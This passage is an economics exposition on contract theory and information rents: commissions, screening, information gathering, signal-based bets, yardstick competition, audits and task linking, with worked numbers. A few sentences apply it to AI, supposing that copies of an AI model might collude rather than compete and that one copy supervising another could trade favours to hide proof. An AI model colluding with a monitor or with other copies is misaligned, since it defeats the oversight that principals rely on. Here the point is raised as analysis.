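The best contract for a principal who knows all the probabilities can pay the agent less for better outcomes. In one of Dütting and colleagues' examples, the agent gets 3.93 for an outcome worth 5, 2.04 for an outcome worth 5.1, and nothing for an outcome worth 5.2. A salesperson on these terms would hide orders to earn more. Most real incentive contracts are closer to a linear contract, or commission, which pays the agent a fixed share of the value produced.

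A commission often earns the principal almost as much as the best contract. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* gives an example with three actions in which the first best is 4 and the principal gets 3.5 from the best contract and 3 from the best commission. Dütting and colleagues show that when the agent has n possible actions, the best contract can earn the principal up to n times as much as the best commission. They also show that the best commission always earns the principal at least 1/n of the first best, without the three conditions that Balmaceda and colleagues need.

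Their worst case has the same expected values and costs as the table above. The only difference is that each effort level always produces its own outcome, worth 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. A principal who sees an outcome of 1,000 knows that the agent chose the top level, so it can pay 996.3 for that outcome and nothing for any other, and keep the whole surplus of 3.7. A commission must give the agent 99.9% of the outcome's value to secure the top level, which leaves the principal 1. In the table, where the principal sees only success or failure, no contract beats a commission. The agent earns a rent there because the principal can infer so little about its effort from the outcome.

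Dütting and colleagues find that the gap between the best contract and the best commission also grows no faster than the logarithm of the spread in expected rewards, or of the spread in costs. A commission is therefore far from optimal only when the agent has many options and both spreads are huge. They also find that a commission gives the principal the best guaranteed return if the principal knows only the average outcome of each action. A related argument supports commissions when the agent may have options that the principal does not know about.

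Alon, Dütting and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts*, studied a principal who is also unsure how skilled the agent is, because only the agent knows its cost per unit of effort. They found that the worst case for a commission largely goes away in this setting. That worst case depends on a precise balance between costs and rewards, which cannot hold for every possible agent if costs vary.

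Alon and colleagues consider the uncertainty sufficient if agents with costs near the minimum do not account for most of the first best. Suppose that higher costs are never more likely than lower ones, and that agents with costs up to three times the minimum account for at most a third of the first best. The best commission then guarantees the principal at least a ninth of the first best, however many actions the agent has. If the minimum cost is zero, it guarantees at least a quarter.

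A commission can still do badly when the range of possible costs is wide. If the cost can be anywhere from 1 to 100 but only agents with costs just above 1 are worth hiring, the principal is in nearly the same position as if it knew the cost. But if every cost from zero up to some maximum is equally likely, and the principal would not want costly effort from the least skilled agent, a commission of one half is the best contract of any kind. This matches the earlier screening example, in which the principal offered half the value of the project.

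The finding also applies only when the agent's private information is a single number. Alon and colleagues cite work by Castiglioni and others on agents that privately know both their costs and their chances of success. With such agents, commissions can fall short of the best contract by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the number of possible types, even if the agent has only two actions.

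### Agents that choose complex work

So far the agent's job has been fixed. But an agent that earns more from work that is hard to check has a reason to seek out such work. Biais and Landier (2018), in *Endogenous agency problems and the dynamics of rents*, model this with fund managers who choose how complex their methods are.

Each manager works for two periods, and a new generation starts every period. Managers choose a level of complexity b, between 0 and 1, at the start of their careers and cannot change it later. A manager who makes an effort earns the investor R(b) per period, which rises with complexity up to a point. A manager who shirks risks losing that return but gets a private benefit equal to a fraction b of the expected loss. By the same reasoning as for the bonus above, the manager must receive b·R(b) to make the effort worthwhile. This is a share b of the return, so managers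 who choose more complex methods receive a larger share, and the return itself may also be larger.

Competition from older managers, who have already settled on simpler methods, should limit this only partly, because investors can motivate young managers with less money by deferring their pay. A young manager who fails now loses next period's wage, and so needs less pay this period than an old manager, who has no next period. If managers value next period's pay at half of today's, a young manager needs only half as much in the first period as an old manager with equally complex methods. The young can therefore choose methods twice as complex as those of older managers and still cost no more to hire.

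Suppose investors earn 1 per period on their own and 1.5 with a manager whose complexity is at least 0.1. Complexity above 0.1 doesn't raise earnings further. Investors and managers discount the future at the same rate. Complexity starts at 0.1, rises to 0.2 and then 0.4 over the next two generations, and stops at 0.5, where investors would do just as well on their own. The managers' rent rises from 0.15 to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.75, while the investors' gain from delegating falls from 0.6 to 0.45, 0.15 and zero, so the managers end up with the entire gain.

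Biais and Landier show that the best level of complexity for society lies between the levels investors and managers prefer. Added complexity is worthwhile for society as long as the extra return covers the cost of training managers in it, even if investors lose because rents rise faster than returns. In the numerical example, returns stop rising at 0.1, so any complexity added after that is excessive.

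Productivity gains may not help investors for long. In a simple version of the model, a technological advance that raises the highest possible return makes complexity rise again until rents have absorbed the whole improvement. If the same happened with other kinds of agent, rents would eventually grow faster than the value of the work, contrary to Hanson's guess that the two would grow at roughly the same rate.

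This outcome depends on investors learning how complex a manager's methods are only after meeting the manager, and on search being costly. Even a tiny search cost stops managers of the same generation from competing, because an investor who expects the next manager's methods to be no simpler has no reason to look. If search were free, there would also be equilibria with less complexity, including one at the level investors prefer. A principal who could compare agents' methods in advance, or insist on simple ones, might avoid the problem.

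Rents rise more slowly where turnover is high, because deferred pay is then less useful and young managers have less of an advantage over old ones. If experience makes old managers much more productive, rents jump straight to their maximum. Managers with all the bargaining power would also take the whole gain at once, but would have no reason to choose needless complexity, because they could get their share without it.

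Biais and Landier compared these predictions with data from 2010 to 2016 on US companies in 180 industries. They measured complexity by how many functions each executive had and how often the word "complex" appeared in companies' annual reports. Pay grew faster in industries where complexity increased more, by about 12 percentage points for a one-standard-deviation difference. It grew more slowly where turnover was higher. They do not claim that complexity caused the increases. Executives with more functions might also be paid more because they have more responsibility, whether or not their work is harder to check.

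### Agents that design the job

*Optimal Technology Design* (Garrett, Georgiadis and colleagues, 2023) gives the agent still more freedom by letting it choose the cost of every possible way of working before the principal offers a contract. An entrepreneur who writes the business plan before approaching an investor has some of this freedom.

Suppose a success is worth 1 to the principal. If the agent made success free, the principal would pay nothing and keep everything, so the agent has to make good work costly to earn a rent. If the agent can design only two ways of working, its best design has a free option that succeeds half the time and an option that costs 0.25 and always succeeds. To get the agent to choose the costly option, the principal has to pay a bonus of 0.25/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5 for success. The principal keeps 0.5, and the agent keeps 0.25 after covering the 0.25 cost it created.

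With unlimited options the agent does better. Garrett and colleagues find that the agent makes any chance of success up to 1/e, or 37%, free, and sets rising costs for anything higher. These costs leave the principal equally well off with any bonus from zero to 0.63, as in the worst case for many effort levels. The principal pays 0.63 and success is certain. Each side ends up with about 0.37, and the remaining 0.26 is wasted. The extra options raise the agent's rent by almost half, but the principal still keeps more than a third of the first best.

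The agent also designs the work so that it can only succeed or fail. According to the slides for *Optimal Project Design*, such outcomes reveal the least about the agent's conduct, which makes the agent more expensive to motivate. The waste can be avoided if the agent can shape the performance measure instead of the work. *Indicator Choice in Pay-for-Performance* (2023) finds that the choice of indicator can shift gains between principal and agent without losing efficiency.

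The principal keeps its 0.37 because it can always pay nothing and hope the project succeeds anyway. Garrett and colleagues find that when failure can do enough damage, this option no longer protects the principal, and the agent can design the project to take the entire surplus. As the possible damage grows further, the agent needs to create less artificial cost, so the waste shrinks towards zero, but the principal still gets nothing.

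## When an agent's extra knowledge helps or hurts the principal

Every information rent comes from something the agent knows, but an agent that knows more does not always earn more. Much depends on when it learns. With the project worth 20 and a cost of 2 or 6, the principal kept 14 when the agent knew its cost before signing, and 16 when the agent signed before finding out, in effect for a price of 4. The principal loses 2 if the agent knows its cost when it signs, even though the agent may know the same in both cases by the time it starts work.

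Prior knowledge therefore helps the principal only if it adds more than 2 to the value of the project. For example, an agent that knows in advance how hard the job is might plan it better. If better planning makes the project worth 23, the principal pays 6 and keeps 17, which is more than the 16 it would keep with an ignorant agent. If planning makes the project worth only 21, the principal keeps 15 and would rather hire an ignorant agent.

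The price of 4 works only if the agent cannot back out when its cost turns out to be 6. If it can, the principal has to offer 6. Krähmer and Strausz (2011), in *The Benefits of Sequential Screening*, credit this point to David Sappington, who showed in 1983 that an agent that learns its cost after signing but cannot bear a loss gets the same contract as one that knew its cost from the start. They consider such agents common. Employees usually have the right to quit, and a company that loses enough on a contract goes out of business and leaves the work undone.

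### Who controls the information

Sometimes the principal holds information that only the agent can interpret. Eső and Szentes (2003), in *The One Who Controls the Information Appropriates Its Rents*, give the example of an army that has developed a vaccine and wants a drug company to produce it. The army's laboratory knows the vaccine's chemistry, but not how the chemistry affects the cost of mass production. The company could work this out from the laboratory's data, but it would then know more about its own costs than the army does. Eső and Szentes prove that the army should still release all the data, and that it then does as well as if it could see what the data mean for the company's costs.

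Suppose the vaccine is worth 10 to the army and the company's cost has two parts. The company knows the first part, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The second part is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, and nobody knows it until the company sees the data.

The army offers the company a menu of entry fees, each giving it the right to deliver at a set price. A fee of 3.4 gives a price of 10, a fee of 2.5 gives 9, and a fee of 1.8 gives 8, with other combinations in between. The company chooses one, pays the fee, studies the data and then decides whether to deliver. A company whose first part is 0 expects to deliver often, so it pays the highest fee to get the highest price, and earns 1.6 on average. A company whose first part is 2 chooses the price of 8 and earns nothing on average.

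The army can charge for the data in advance because, when they sign the contract, the company knows no more than the army about what the data will reveal. The company earns a rent only on its private knowledge of the first part of its cost.

| What the company knows | Army keeps | Company's expected rent | Gain lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing at signing, its full cost before delivery | 4.07 | 0 | 0 |
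| The first part at signing, the second before delivery | 3.27 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| The first part at signing, the second never | 3 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Its full cost at signing | 2.03 | 1.03 | 1.01 |

If the army withheld the data, it would keep 3 instead of 3.27, and the company's rent would be 1 instead of 0.73. The company earns less when it learns more because the data let the army order less often from companies whose first cost part is high, and so pay less rent to the others. To limit that rent, the army still gives up some worthwhile deliveries. A company with a total cost of 8.5 delivers if the first part of its cost is 0, but not if it is 2, because it then chose a price of 8, which is below its cost.

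Eső and Szentes assume that the new information is independent of what the agent already knows, that neither side minds risk in payments, and that an agent of a better type can also produce each extra unit more cheaply. They need a condition on the distribution of types like the one that keeps virtual costs in order. The agent must also sign before it sees the information and bear any loss that results. A company that paid a fee of 1.8 for a price of 8 and then finds that its cost is 9 does not deliver and loses the fee.

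Krähmer and Strausz show that if the agent can quit without loss once it knows its cost, the principal can no longer charge entry fees and gains nothing by offering a menu. The best contract is the single price the principal would offer an agent that had known everything at signing. In the vaccine example, the army would offer 5.5 and get the outcome in the bottom row of the table. In *Information Design and Sequential Screening with Ex Post Participation Constraint*, Heumann (2019) lets the principal design both the contract and how the agent learns. In the best scheme, the agent learns gradually, and each type either produces the efficient quantity or earns no rent.

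### Why an agent may prefer not to know

An agent that can decide how much to learn before the principal makes an offer may choose to remain partly ignorant. Kessler (1998), in *The Value of Ignorance*, studied an agent that chooses its probability of learning the relevant facts. With two possible states of the world, she found no equilibrium in which the agent is perfectly informed, even if a little more information would cost it nothing.

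The low-value project from the start, which was worth 8 and cost either 2 or 6, shows why. If the agent is certain to know its cost, the principal offers 2 and the agent earns nothing. Now suppose the agent learns its cost 75% of the time and otherwise finds out only by doing the work. The principal knows the percentage but not whether the agent has learned its cost. An agent that does not know its cost will refuse a price of 2. The principal therefore does better by offering 4, the average cost, which earns it 2.5 on average, compared with 2.25 from offering 2. An agent that knows its cost is 2 then earns 2, and the agent's expected rent is 0.75.

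The agent can raise its rent to just under 0.8 by learning slightly less than 80% of the time. If it learns more than 80% of the time, the principal goes back to offering 2. If the project were worth 20, ignorance would not help the agent, because the principal would pay an informed agent 6 anyway.

*Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing* (Roesler and Szentes, 2017) derives the partial knowledge that is best for an agent. The agent is a buyer, and the principal is a seller who sets a price knowing how the buyer learns but not what the buyer has learned. In the paper's example, the item is equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1 to the buyer, and is worth nothing to the seller.

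| What the buyer learns | Price | Seller earns | Buyer earns | Gain lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| The best partial information | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| The exact value | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

With the best partial information, the chance that the buyer's estimate is at least x is about 0.2/x for x between 0.2 and 0.87. This is the same pattern that left a principal with so little in screening theory. The seller earns 0.2 from any price in that range, and so is willing to charge the lowest. At that price the buyer always buys, sometimes paying more than the item turns out to be worth. The information therefore helps the buyer only by keeping higher prices from earning the seller more, not by improving the buyer's decisions. The seller would do better with a fully informed buyer, and best with a completely ignorant one.

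The buyer's strategy fails if the seller cannot see how the buyer learns. *Learning Before Trading* (Ravid, Roesler and Szentes, 2021) examines this case when learning has a small cost. A buyer who expected a price of 0.2 would buy regardless, so would not pay for information. Information is worth buying only if the price is high enough that the buyer might decide against the purchase. As the cost of learning shrinks towards zero, the buyer ends up with the same partial information as before, but the price rises to about 0.715. The seller still earns about 0.2, and the buyer earns just over 0.04. Both would be better off if the buyer knew the value, and Ravid and colleagues conclude that having information may be much better than being able to get it cheaply.

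### Paying an agent not to look

An agent may also be able to investigate its costs after seeing the offer but before signing. *Gathering Information before Signing a Contract* (Crémer and Khalil, 1992) found that the principal should then offer a contract that gives the agent no reason to investigate.

Suppose the agent on the project worth 20 can pay 0.5 to learn the project's cost before signing. At a price of 4, an agent that signs without looking breaks even. An agent that looks first can refuse the job if the cost is 6, so it makes 2 half the time, or 0.5 on average after paying for the investigation. The agent will therefore look, and the principal will lose the job half the time. At a price of 5, the agent earns 1 on average whether it looks or not, so the principal can offer 5 and the agent signs without looking.

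The agent earns a rent of 1 on knowledge it does not have. In general, the rent here is 2 minus twice the cost of looking, so it is 2 when looking is free and falls to zero when looking costs 1 or more. *Monopoly, Product Quality, and Costly Information* (2022) similarly finds that when a seller wants to discourage a buyer from learning, the buyer's rent rises as learning becomes cheaper. An agent that gets better at finding things out can therefore become more expensive to hire even if it never uses that ability.

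The principal does worse if the agent can investigate before it receives an offer, a case studied in *Strategic information gathering before a contract is offered* (Crémer, Khalil and Rochet, 1998). If the principal expected the agent to be ignorant, it would offer 4, which would give the agent a reason to look. If it expected the agent to know its cost, it would offer 6, which the agent would accept without needing to look. Crémer and colleagues find that when the cost of looking is neither very high nor very low, the agent looks only some of the time. In the example, the agent looks a quarter of the time, and the principal offers 4 and 6 equally often. The principal keeps 14 on average, compared with 15 when it can make its offer first.

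In *Gathering Information Before Signing a Contract*, Hoppe and Schmitz tested this kind of theory in an experiment with 508 participants. They found it a useful guide to the relative size of principals' offers and to agents' decisions about gathering information.

### Paying an agent to look

Investigation was wasteful in those examples because the project was worth doing at either cost. It would be useful if the project were worth 20 and the cost were 2 or 30. Going ahead without knowing the cost would gain 4 on average. If a survey costing 1 could reveal the cost first, the project would go ahead only when the cost was 2, and the average gain would be 8 after paying for the survey.

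The principal cannot get the survey done by reimbursing its cost of 1, because it cannot observe the survey. The agent could skip it, report that the job was too expensive and keep the money. The principal can instead offer 4 for the finished job and nothing otherwise. An agent that does the survey then makes 1 if the news is good and loses 1 if it is bad, so it breaks even on average. If the survey cost 3, the price would have to be 8, and the agent would make or lose 3, so the gap between the agent's payoffs has to grow with the cost of the survey.

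*Information Management in Incentive Problems* (Lewis and Sappington, 1997) studies an agent that first gathers planning information and then makes an unobserved effort to reduce costs. The best contracts have extreme payoffs. Some contracts on the menu make the agent's pay depend very strongly on its costs, while under others the principal bears a large part of them. These distortions all disappear if the principal can hire one agent to plan the work and another to do it, because a planner that will not do the work has no reason to exaggerate its cost. The principal then gets its preferred outcome, minus any savings it would have made by having one agent do both.

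In these models the agent learns either everything or nothing. Szalay's *Contracts with Endogenous Information* (2005) instead lets a seller choose how much effort to put into estimating its costs before accepting a buyer's contract. Information is always valuable to the seller, because a better estimate helps it choose from the menu. For example, under the earlier menu for an agent with a unit cost of 1, 2 or 3, an agent that didn't know its cost could expect to earn 6, while one that did would earn 6.7 on average.

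The seller's information can help or hurt the buyer. A well-informed seller has more extreme cost estimates, so the buyer gets cheaper supplies when the news is good and more expensive ones when it is bad. Szalay finds that the buyer always wants the seller to learn at least something. To prevent all learning, the buyer would have to order a fixed amount and pay as if the cost were the highest possible. Whether the buyer wants to encourage or discourage further learning depends on how fast the value of extra units falls and on how the seller's estimates are distributed. To encourage learning, the buyer orders more than usual when the cost is lower than expected and less than usual when it is higher. To discourage it, the buyer varies the orders less with cost.

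### When knowledge raises rent faster than value

An agent's knowledge can be worth much less than the rent it earns, as the same menu shows. If the agent did not know its unit cost and could not back out, the principal would order 9 units at 2 each and keep 40.5. If both sides knew the cost, the average gain would be 40.8. Knowing the cost therefore adds only 0.3 to the value of the work, because it changes the best order by at most one unit. But if only the agent knows the cost, its average rent is 6.7 and the principal keeps 33.3. The rent is much larger than 0.3 because it depends on how much costs differ for work the principal would order anyway, not on how much knowing the cost changes the best order.

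Knowing the cost changes more decisions when the range of possible costs is wider. The table below shows how much the principal keeps from a project that is worth 1 and whose cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some maximum.

| Highest possible cost | Agent learns its cost only by doing the work | Agent knows its cost when it signs | Agent learns its cost after signing and cannot back out |
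| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

If the cost can never exceed the project's worth, the work is always worth doing, so the agent's prior knowledge of the cost adds no value and only costs the principal money. If the cost can be higher, that knowledge can prevent some projects that would cost more than they are worth. This benefit doesn't make up for the rent and distortion until the highest possible cost is about 1.7 times the project's worth. Beyond that, the principal would rather have an agent that knows its cost at signing than one that learns it only when the work is done.

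In every row, the principal does at least as well with an agent that learns its cost after signing, because the principal can charge an entry fee equal to the agent's expected gain. If the agent can quit without paying, the principal gets only what it would keep from an agent that knew its cost at signing. More knowledge is therefore most likely to raise rent faster than value when the work is nearly always worth doing and the principal cannot hold the agent to terms it accepted before learning its cost.

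## What reduces rents: outside signals, competition, many tasks and audits

A principal can still recover some or all of the rent from an agent who already knows its cost. On the project worth 20, with a cost of 2 or 6, the low-cost agent kept 4 because it could claim a cost of 6 at no risk. The principal can make that claim risky or limit how much the agent gains from it.

### Bets on an outside signal

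Suppose a public signal of the cost appears after the agent has signed, such as the costs of a similar firm in a neighbouring market. The signal is right 80% of the time, whether the cost is high or low. The principal pays 2 to an agent that reports a cost of 2. An agent that reports a cost of 6 gets 6 and must accept a bet that pays it 1.33 if the signal indicates a high cost and takes 5.33 from it if the signal indicates a low one.

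An agent whose cost is 6 wins the bet four times out of five and breaks even on average. A low-cost agent that claims a cost of 6 loses four times out of five. Its average loss of 4 on the bet cancels its gain from the higher price, so it has no reason to lie, and the principal keeps the full 16.

Danau and Vinella (2016), in *On the optimal use of correlated information in contractual design*, credit this kind of bet to Riordan and Sappington (1988). The fine it requires is

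fine = gain from lying × p/(p − p′),

where p is the chance that the signal supports the claim if the claim is true, and p′ is the chance that it does so if the claim is false. A poor signal can remove the whole rent too, but only with much larger stakes.

| Accuracy of the signal | Reward | Fine | Low-cost agent's rent if no agent can lose more than 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 0.22 | 4.2 | 0.21 |
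| 80% | 1.33 | 5.3 | 1 |
| 55% | 18 | 22 | 3.27 |
| 51% | 98 | 102 | 3.84 |

The honest high-cost agent needs enough money to cover the fine, because it has to pay whenever the signal is wrong. If it can't afford the fine, the principal has to make payments depend less on the signal and leave the low-cost agent some rent.

In an auction, the other bids can serve as the signal. In *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, Crémer and McLean (1988) worked out exactly when a seller can use what bidders know about each other to earn as much as if it knew what each would pay. This depends on whether the seller can construct suitable lotteries. According to *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003), Crémer and McLean, and later McAfee and Reny, showed that the seller can extract the full surplus in "nearly all auctions", but Robert then showed that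 this fails if bidders have limited liability or dislike risk. The paper adds that it also fails if payments depend only on the bids, as in most familiar auctions.

Bets are harder to design when the agent's cost can take more than two values. Suppose the cost is 2, 4 or 6, and the signal reads "high" 20%, 30% or 80% of the time. To stop the cost-2 agent from claiming a cost of 4, the bet attached to that claim must pay at least 20 more for a win than for a loss. But a cost-6 agent that claimed a cost of 4 would then lose 2 on the price and gain 10 on average from the bet. Danau and Vinella find that a signal with more possible readings helps, because the principal can then use three levels of payoff instead of two. They also find cases in which the principal pays no rent but still has to distort how much work it orders.

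### Shared beliefs

The bet works only if both sides agree on how reliable the signal is. If the principal thinks the signal is right 80% of the time and a high-cost agent thinks 75%, the agent expects to lose 0.33 and turns the job down. If their estimates are 55% and 50%, the same five-point disagreement raises the agent's expected loss to 2.

Zvika Neeman raised a more basic objection. The bet separates the two kinds of agent only because they expect different readings from the signal. A low-cost agent that expected the same readings as a high-cost agent would think the bet fair and keep its rent of 4, and no other bet would separate them either. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, show that the earlier results depend on excluding such agents. They consider a set of possible priors (descriptions of what everyone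 might know and believe) that includes every mixture of its members. If even one prior in the set contains agents whose beliefs do not reveal their preferences, almost none of the priors allows full extraction.

An agent that can predict the signal's mistakes can exploit the 80% bet, even if the signal is as accurate as before, because it knows more about the signal than the principal does. A low-cost agent would claim a cost of 6 only when it knew the signal would be wrong, collecting 5.33 each time, or 1.07 on average. A high-cost agent would refuse the job whenever it expected a wrong reading.

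### When an agent reveals a signal

Sometimes only the agent knows that a useful signal exists. Wang, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Information Elicitation in Agency Games*, ask when the agent would tell the principal about it. In their model, the agent decides whether to tell before it learns its cost or the signal's value. It sees both before choosing whether to do the job, so the principal can vary the price with the signal but cannot make the agent work at a loss. The principal is never worse off for knowing about the signal. The agent loses rent on cheap jobs, but the principal may become willing to pay for expensive jobs it would otherwise have forgone.

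The low-value project, worth 8, shows the second effect. Without a signal, the principal offers 2 and the agent earns nothing. With a signal that is right 80% of the time, the principal offers 6 after a high reading and 2 after a low one. A low-cost agent now earns 4 whenever the signal is wrong. The agent's expected rent is therefore 0.4, and the principal's expected profit rises from 3 to 3.4. Because both gain, the agent reveals the signal.

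If the project is worth 20, the agent keeps quiet about the signal. Without it, the principal pays 6, which gives the agent an expected rent of 2. With it, the principal would offer only 2 after a low reading. The agent's expected rent would fall to 0.4, and high-cost agents with a mistaken low reading would turn the job down. The principal would gain only 0.2 while the agent would lose 1.6, so their combined payoff is 1.4 higher when the agent keeps quiet.

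Wang and colleagues find that an agent often prefers to reveal a noisy version of the signal. On the project worth 8, the agent would do best to add noise until the signal was right just over two-thirds of the time, which would raise its expected rent to almost 0.67. If the signal were any noisier, the principal would go back to offering 2.

### Competition

Suppose n agents bid for a job, and each one's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The principal gives the job to the lowest bidder and pays it the second-lowest bid. Each agent does best to bid its true cost, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it receives. On average the lowest cost is 1/(n + 1) and the second-lowest is 2/(n + 1). The winner's expected rent is the difference, 1/(n + 1), which is about 0.33 with two bidders and 0.1 with nine.

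According to Armstrong and Sappington, adding bidders both reduces the rent and makes it more likely that one of them is very good at the job. With nine bidders, the principal pays 0.2 on average, of which half covers the winner's cost and half is its rent.

The winner's rent depends on how much lower its cost is than the next-best bidder's. An agent with a cost of 2 earns a rent of 4 in this auction if every rival has a cost of 6, even with a thousand rivals. Agents with identical costs earn no rent. Two copies of the same AI model have the same cost, so if they actually compete, each should undercut the other until the price equals that cost, and the principal does not need to know what it is.

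A regulator can make monopolies in separate markets compete by comparing their costs. Armstrong and Sappington describe one such scheme, yardstick competition, which Andrei Shleifer proposed in 1985. The regulator oversees several identical firms and observes what each spends on cost reduction and its resulting unit cost, but not what savings are possible. It sets each firm's price equal to the average unit cost of the others and reimburses the firm for the others' average spending on cost reduction.

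Suppose each firm sells 10 units that cost 5 each to make, and can cut the unit cost by x by spending 2.5x². The best cut is 2, which costs 10 and saves 20. If the other firms make this cut, the remaining firm is paid 3 per unit plus a lump sum of 10, for a total of 40. It breaks even if it makes the same cut. If it makes no cut, it spends 50 and loses 10. Each firm's revenue depends only on what the others do, so it keeps the full benefit of any saving it makes, and no firm earns a rent.

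The scheme works less well if the markets differ in ways the regulator does not understand. Some firms then earn rents because their markets are easy, while others lose money through no fault of their own. The scheme also discourages a firm from spending that would lower other firms' costs, because the price it can charge falls when their costs fall.

### What collusion costs

If two firms have related costs, each firm's reported cost can also serve as the signal for the other. Suppose both face the 80% bet on this basis. If one firm is honest, the other does best to be honest too. But if both always claim a cost of 6, each wins its bet every time. A low-cost firm then makes 5.33, more than the 4 it would earn with no bet. With a 55% signal, it would make 22.

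Armstrong and Sappington note that several economists have found ways to redesign the rewards so that firms acting separately do not reach this outcome. Firms that can coordinate openly are harder to deal with. Laffont and Martimort (1997) and Tangerås (2002) analysed that case, and Tangerås found that yardstick competition has negligible value as the firms' private information becomes perfectly correlated. Identical copies of an AI model would therefore be among the least useful agents to compare if they colluded, even though they would be the easiest to play off against each other if they competed.

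An agent may also collude with whoever is watching it. Armstrong and Sappington credit Tirole (1986) with the first analysis of this problem, and present a version in which a government employs a regulator to look for proof that a firm's costs are low. The firm can bribe the regulator to hide the proof, but the bribe costs the firm more than it is worth to the regulator. To prevent this, the government must offer the regulator a reward large enough that matching it would cost the firm more than the rent at stake.

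On the project worth 20, suppose the regulator finds proof half the time when the cost is low, and that a bribe worth 1 to the regulator costs the firm 1.25. The firm would spend up to its rent of 4 to keep the proof hidden, which buys a bribe worth 3.2, so the government has to offer the regulator a reward of 3.2 for reporting it. Each proof then saves the government 0.8 instead of the 4 it would save without the threat of collusion, a loss of four-fifths of the regulator's value. If a bribe worth 1 cost the firm only 1, the reward would have to be 4 and the regulator would save the government nothing. A copy of an AI model that supervised another copy might be in this position if the two could trade favours without losing any value in the exchange.

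The government can also reduce the rent at stake by ordering less from firms that report high costs. In this model, the possibility of bribery hurts the firm, because the government orders even less to make bribes less tempting. Rewarding the regulator is expensive because, as in other cases of limited liability, the regulator's pay can never fall below zero.

### Rationing claims across many tasks

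A principal with many similar tasks can limit how often the agent makes a given claim. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005) showed in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* that such limits can nearly eliminate the cost of hidden knowledge.

Suppose an agent has 100 tasks, each equally likely to be easy or hard. The principal wants it to have extra time for the hard ones. The agent wants extra time on every task but values it more on hard ones. If the principal asked about each task separately, the agent would call them all hard. So the principal tells the agent to label exactly 50 tasks hard, and the agent does best to use those labels on tasks that really are hard.

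There will rarely be exactly 50 hard tasks, so the agent has to mislabel a few, about 4 out of 100 on average. With 10,000 tasks it would mislabel about 40, or 0.4%. The mislabeled share shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tasks.

The same averaging reduces rents when the principal pays for the work. Suppose the principal has 100 projects, each worth 20 and costing 2 or 6, and offers a single price for all of them. The total cost averages 400 and is rarely above 440. If the principal offers 440, the agent accepts about 98% of the time and earns a rent of about 0.4 per project, compared with 2 when the principal buys each project separately. With 10,000 projects, a total price of 4.04 per project is accepted just as often and leaves a rent of 0.04 per project.

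Matsushima, Miyazaki and Yagi (2010), in *Role of Linking Mechanisms in Multitask Agency with Hidden Information*, studied a principal that hires one agent for many tasks. They found that rationing claims can achieve almost exactly the same outcomes as incentive pay with unlimited fines, without paying any information rent. Both methods require that the agent not want to swap its claims between tasks. If the agent valued extra time more on easy tasks, because it could spend more of that time idle, it would use its 50 claims on the easy ones.

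An agent may also lie more often than the ration requires. In *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) give an example with three tasks and three labels, A, B and C, each of which the agent must use once. If the true labels are A, A and B, the agent can report A, C, B, which contains one lie. But if it would lose a lot by calling an A task C, it may prefer to report A, B, C, which contains two. The original paper's limit on lying was therefore too strict, but the share of lies still shrinks towards zero as tasks are added.

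Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, calculated how well quotas work when the number of tasks is limited. If a doctor has 200 patients and a fixed quota for each of three medicines, at most 10% of patients will get the wrong one on average. If the doctor has many patients and the quota understates the need for one medicine by one percentage point, fewer than 2% will get the wrong one. They also proved that no other scheme without payments can offer a better guarantee.

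These results require the hidden facts to vary independently from task to task. If the agent's cost is 2 on all 100 projects or 6 on all of them, the total cost is 200 or 600, and the principal faces the original problem with every number multiplied by 100. An agent's general ability is a hidden fact of this kind, since it affects every task the agent does. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) finds that a principal gains nothing by linking its tasks if it knows nothing about how they are related and wants the best worst-case guarantee.

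Jackson and Sonnenschein also require the agent to accept or refuse all the decisions together, and it rarely wants to refuse when there are many. Their result can fail if the agent can withdraw from single decisions, because it could then lie selectively and drop the cases where the lie worked out badly.

### Audits

The principal can also check the agent's claims directly. *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (Baron and Besanko, 1984) studies a regulator that sets a firm's price and can then pay to observe its actual cost. The best policy is to audit only when the firm reports a high cost, and to order a refund to consumers if the actual cost is lower than the report implied.

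Suppose the principal can audit the project worth 20 at a cost of 1.5, and the audit always reveals the project's true cost. The principal pays 6 to an agent that reports a high cost, and audits some of these reports at random. An agent caught lying must refund 4 and pay a fine. The larger the fine, the fewer audits the principal needs.

| Fine on top of the refund | Share of high-cost reports audited | Average spending on audits | Principal keeps |
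| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 0.75 | 15.25 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.375 | 15.63 |
| 36 | 10% | 0.075 | 15.93 |
| 396 | 1% | 0.0075 | 15.99 |

Even with no fine, the principal gets more than the 14.5 it got by inspecting every project before making an offer, because it now pays for an audit only when the agent reports a high cost. With unlimited fines, it could get as close as it liked to the first best of 16 while auditing almost nobody. If the agent could pay no more than 1 on top of the refund, the principal would have to audit 80% of high-cost reports.

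An honest agent never pays a fine in this example because the audit is always right. An audit that is right only 80% of the time is like the earlier bet, except that the bet takes place only when the principal audits. If the principal audits one report in ten, the fine has to be ten times as large, about 53 instead of 5.3, and an honest high-cost agent will sometimes have to pay it. Random audits therefore save the most money when they are accurate and the agent can bear a large loss.

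The principal also has to commit in advance to auditing. If the threat of an audit deters lying, every report of a high cost is true, and each audit costs 1.5 and finds no lie. A principal that could decide after hearing the report would prefer to skip the audit and save the money, and an agent that expected this would lie.

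## Theory of weak principals and far more capable agents

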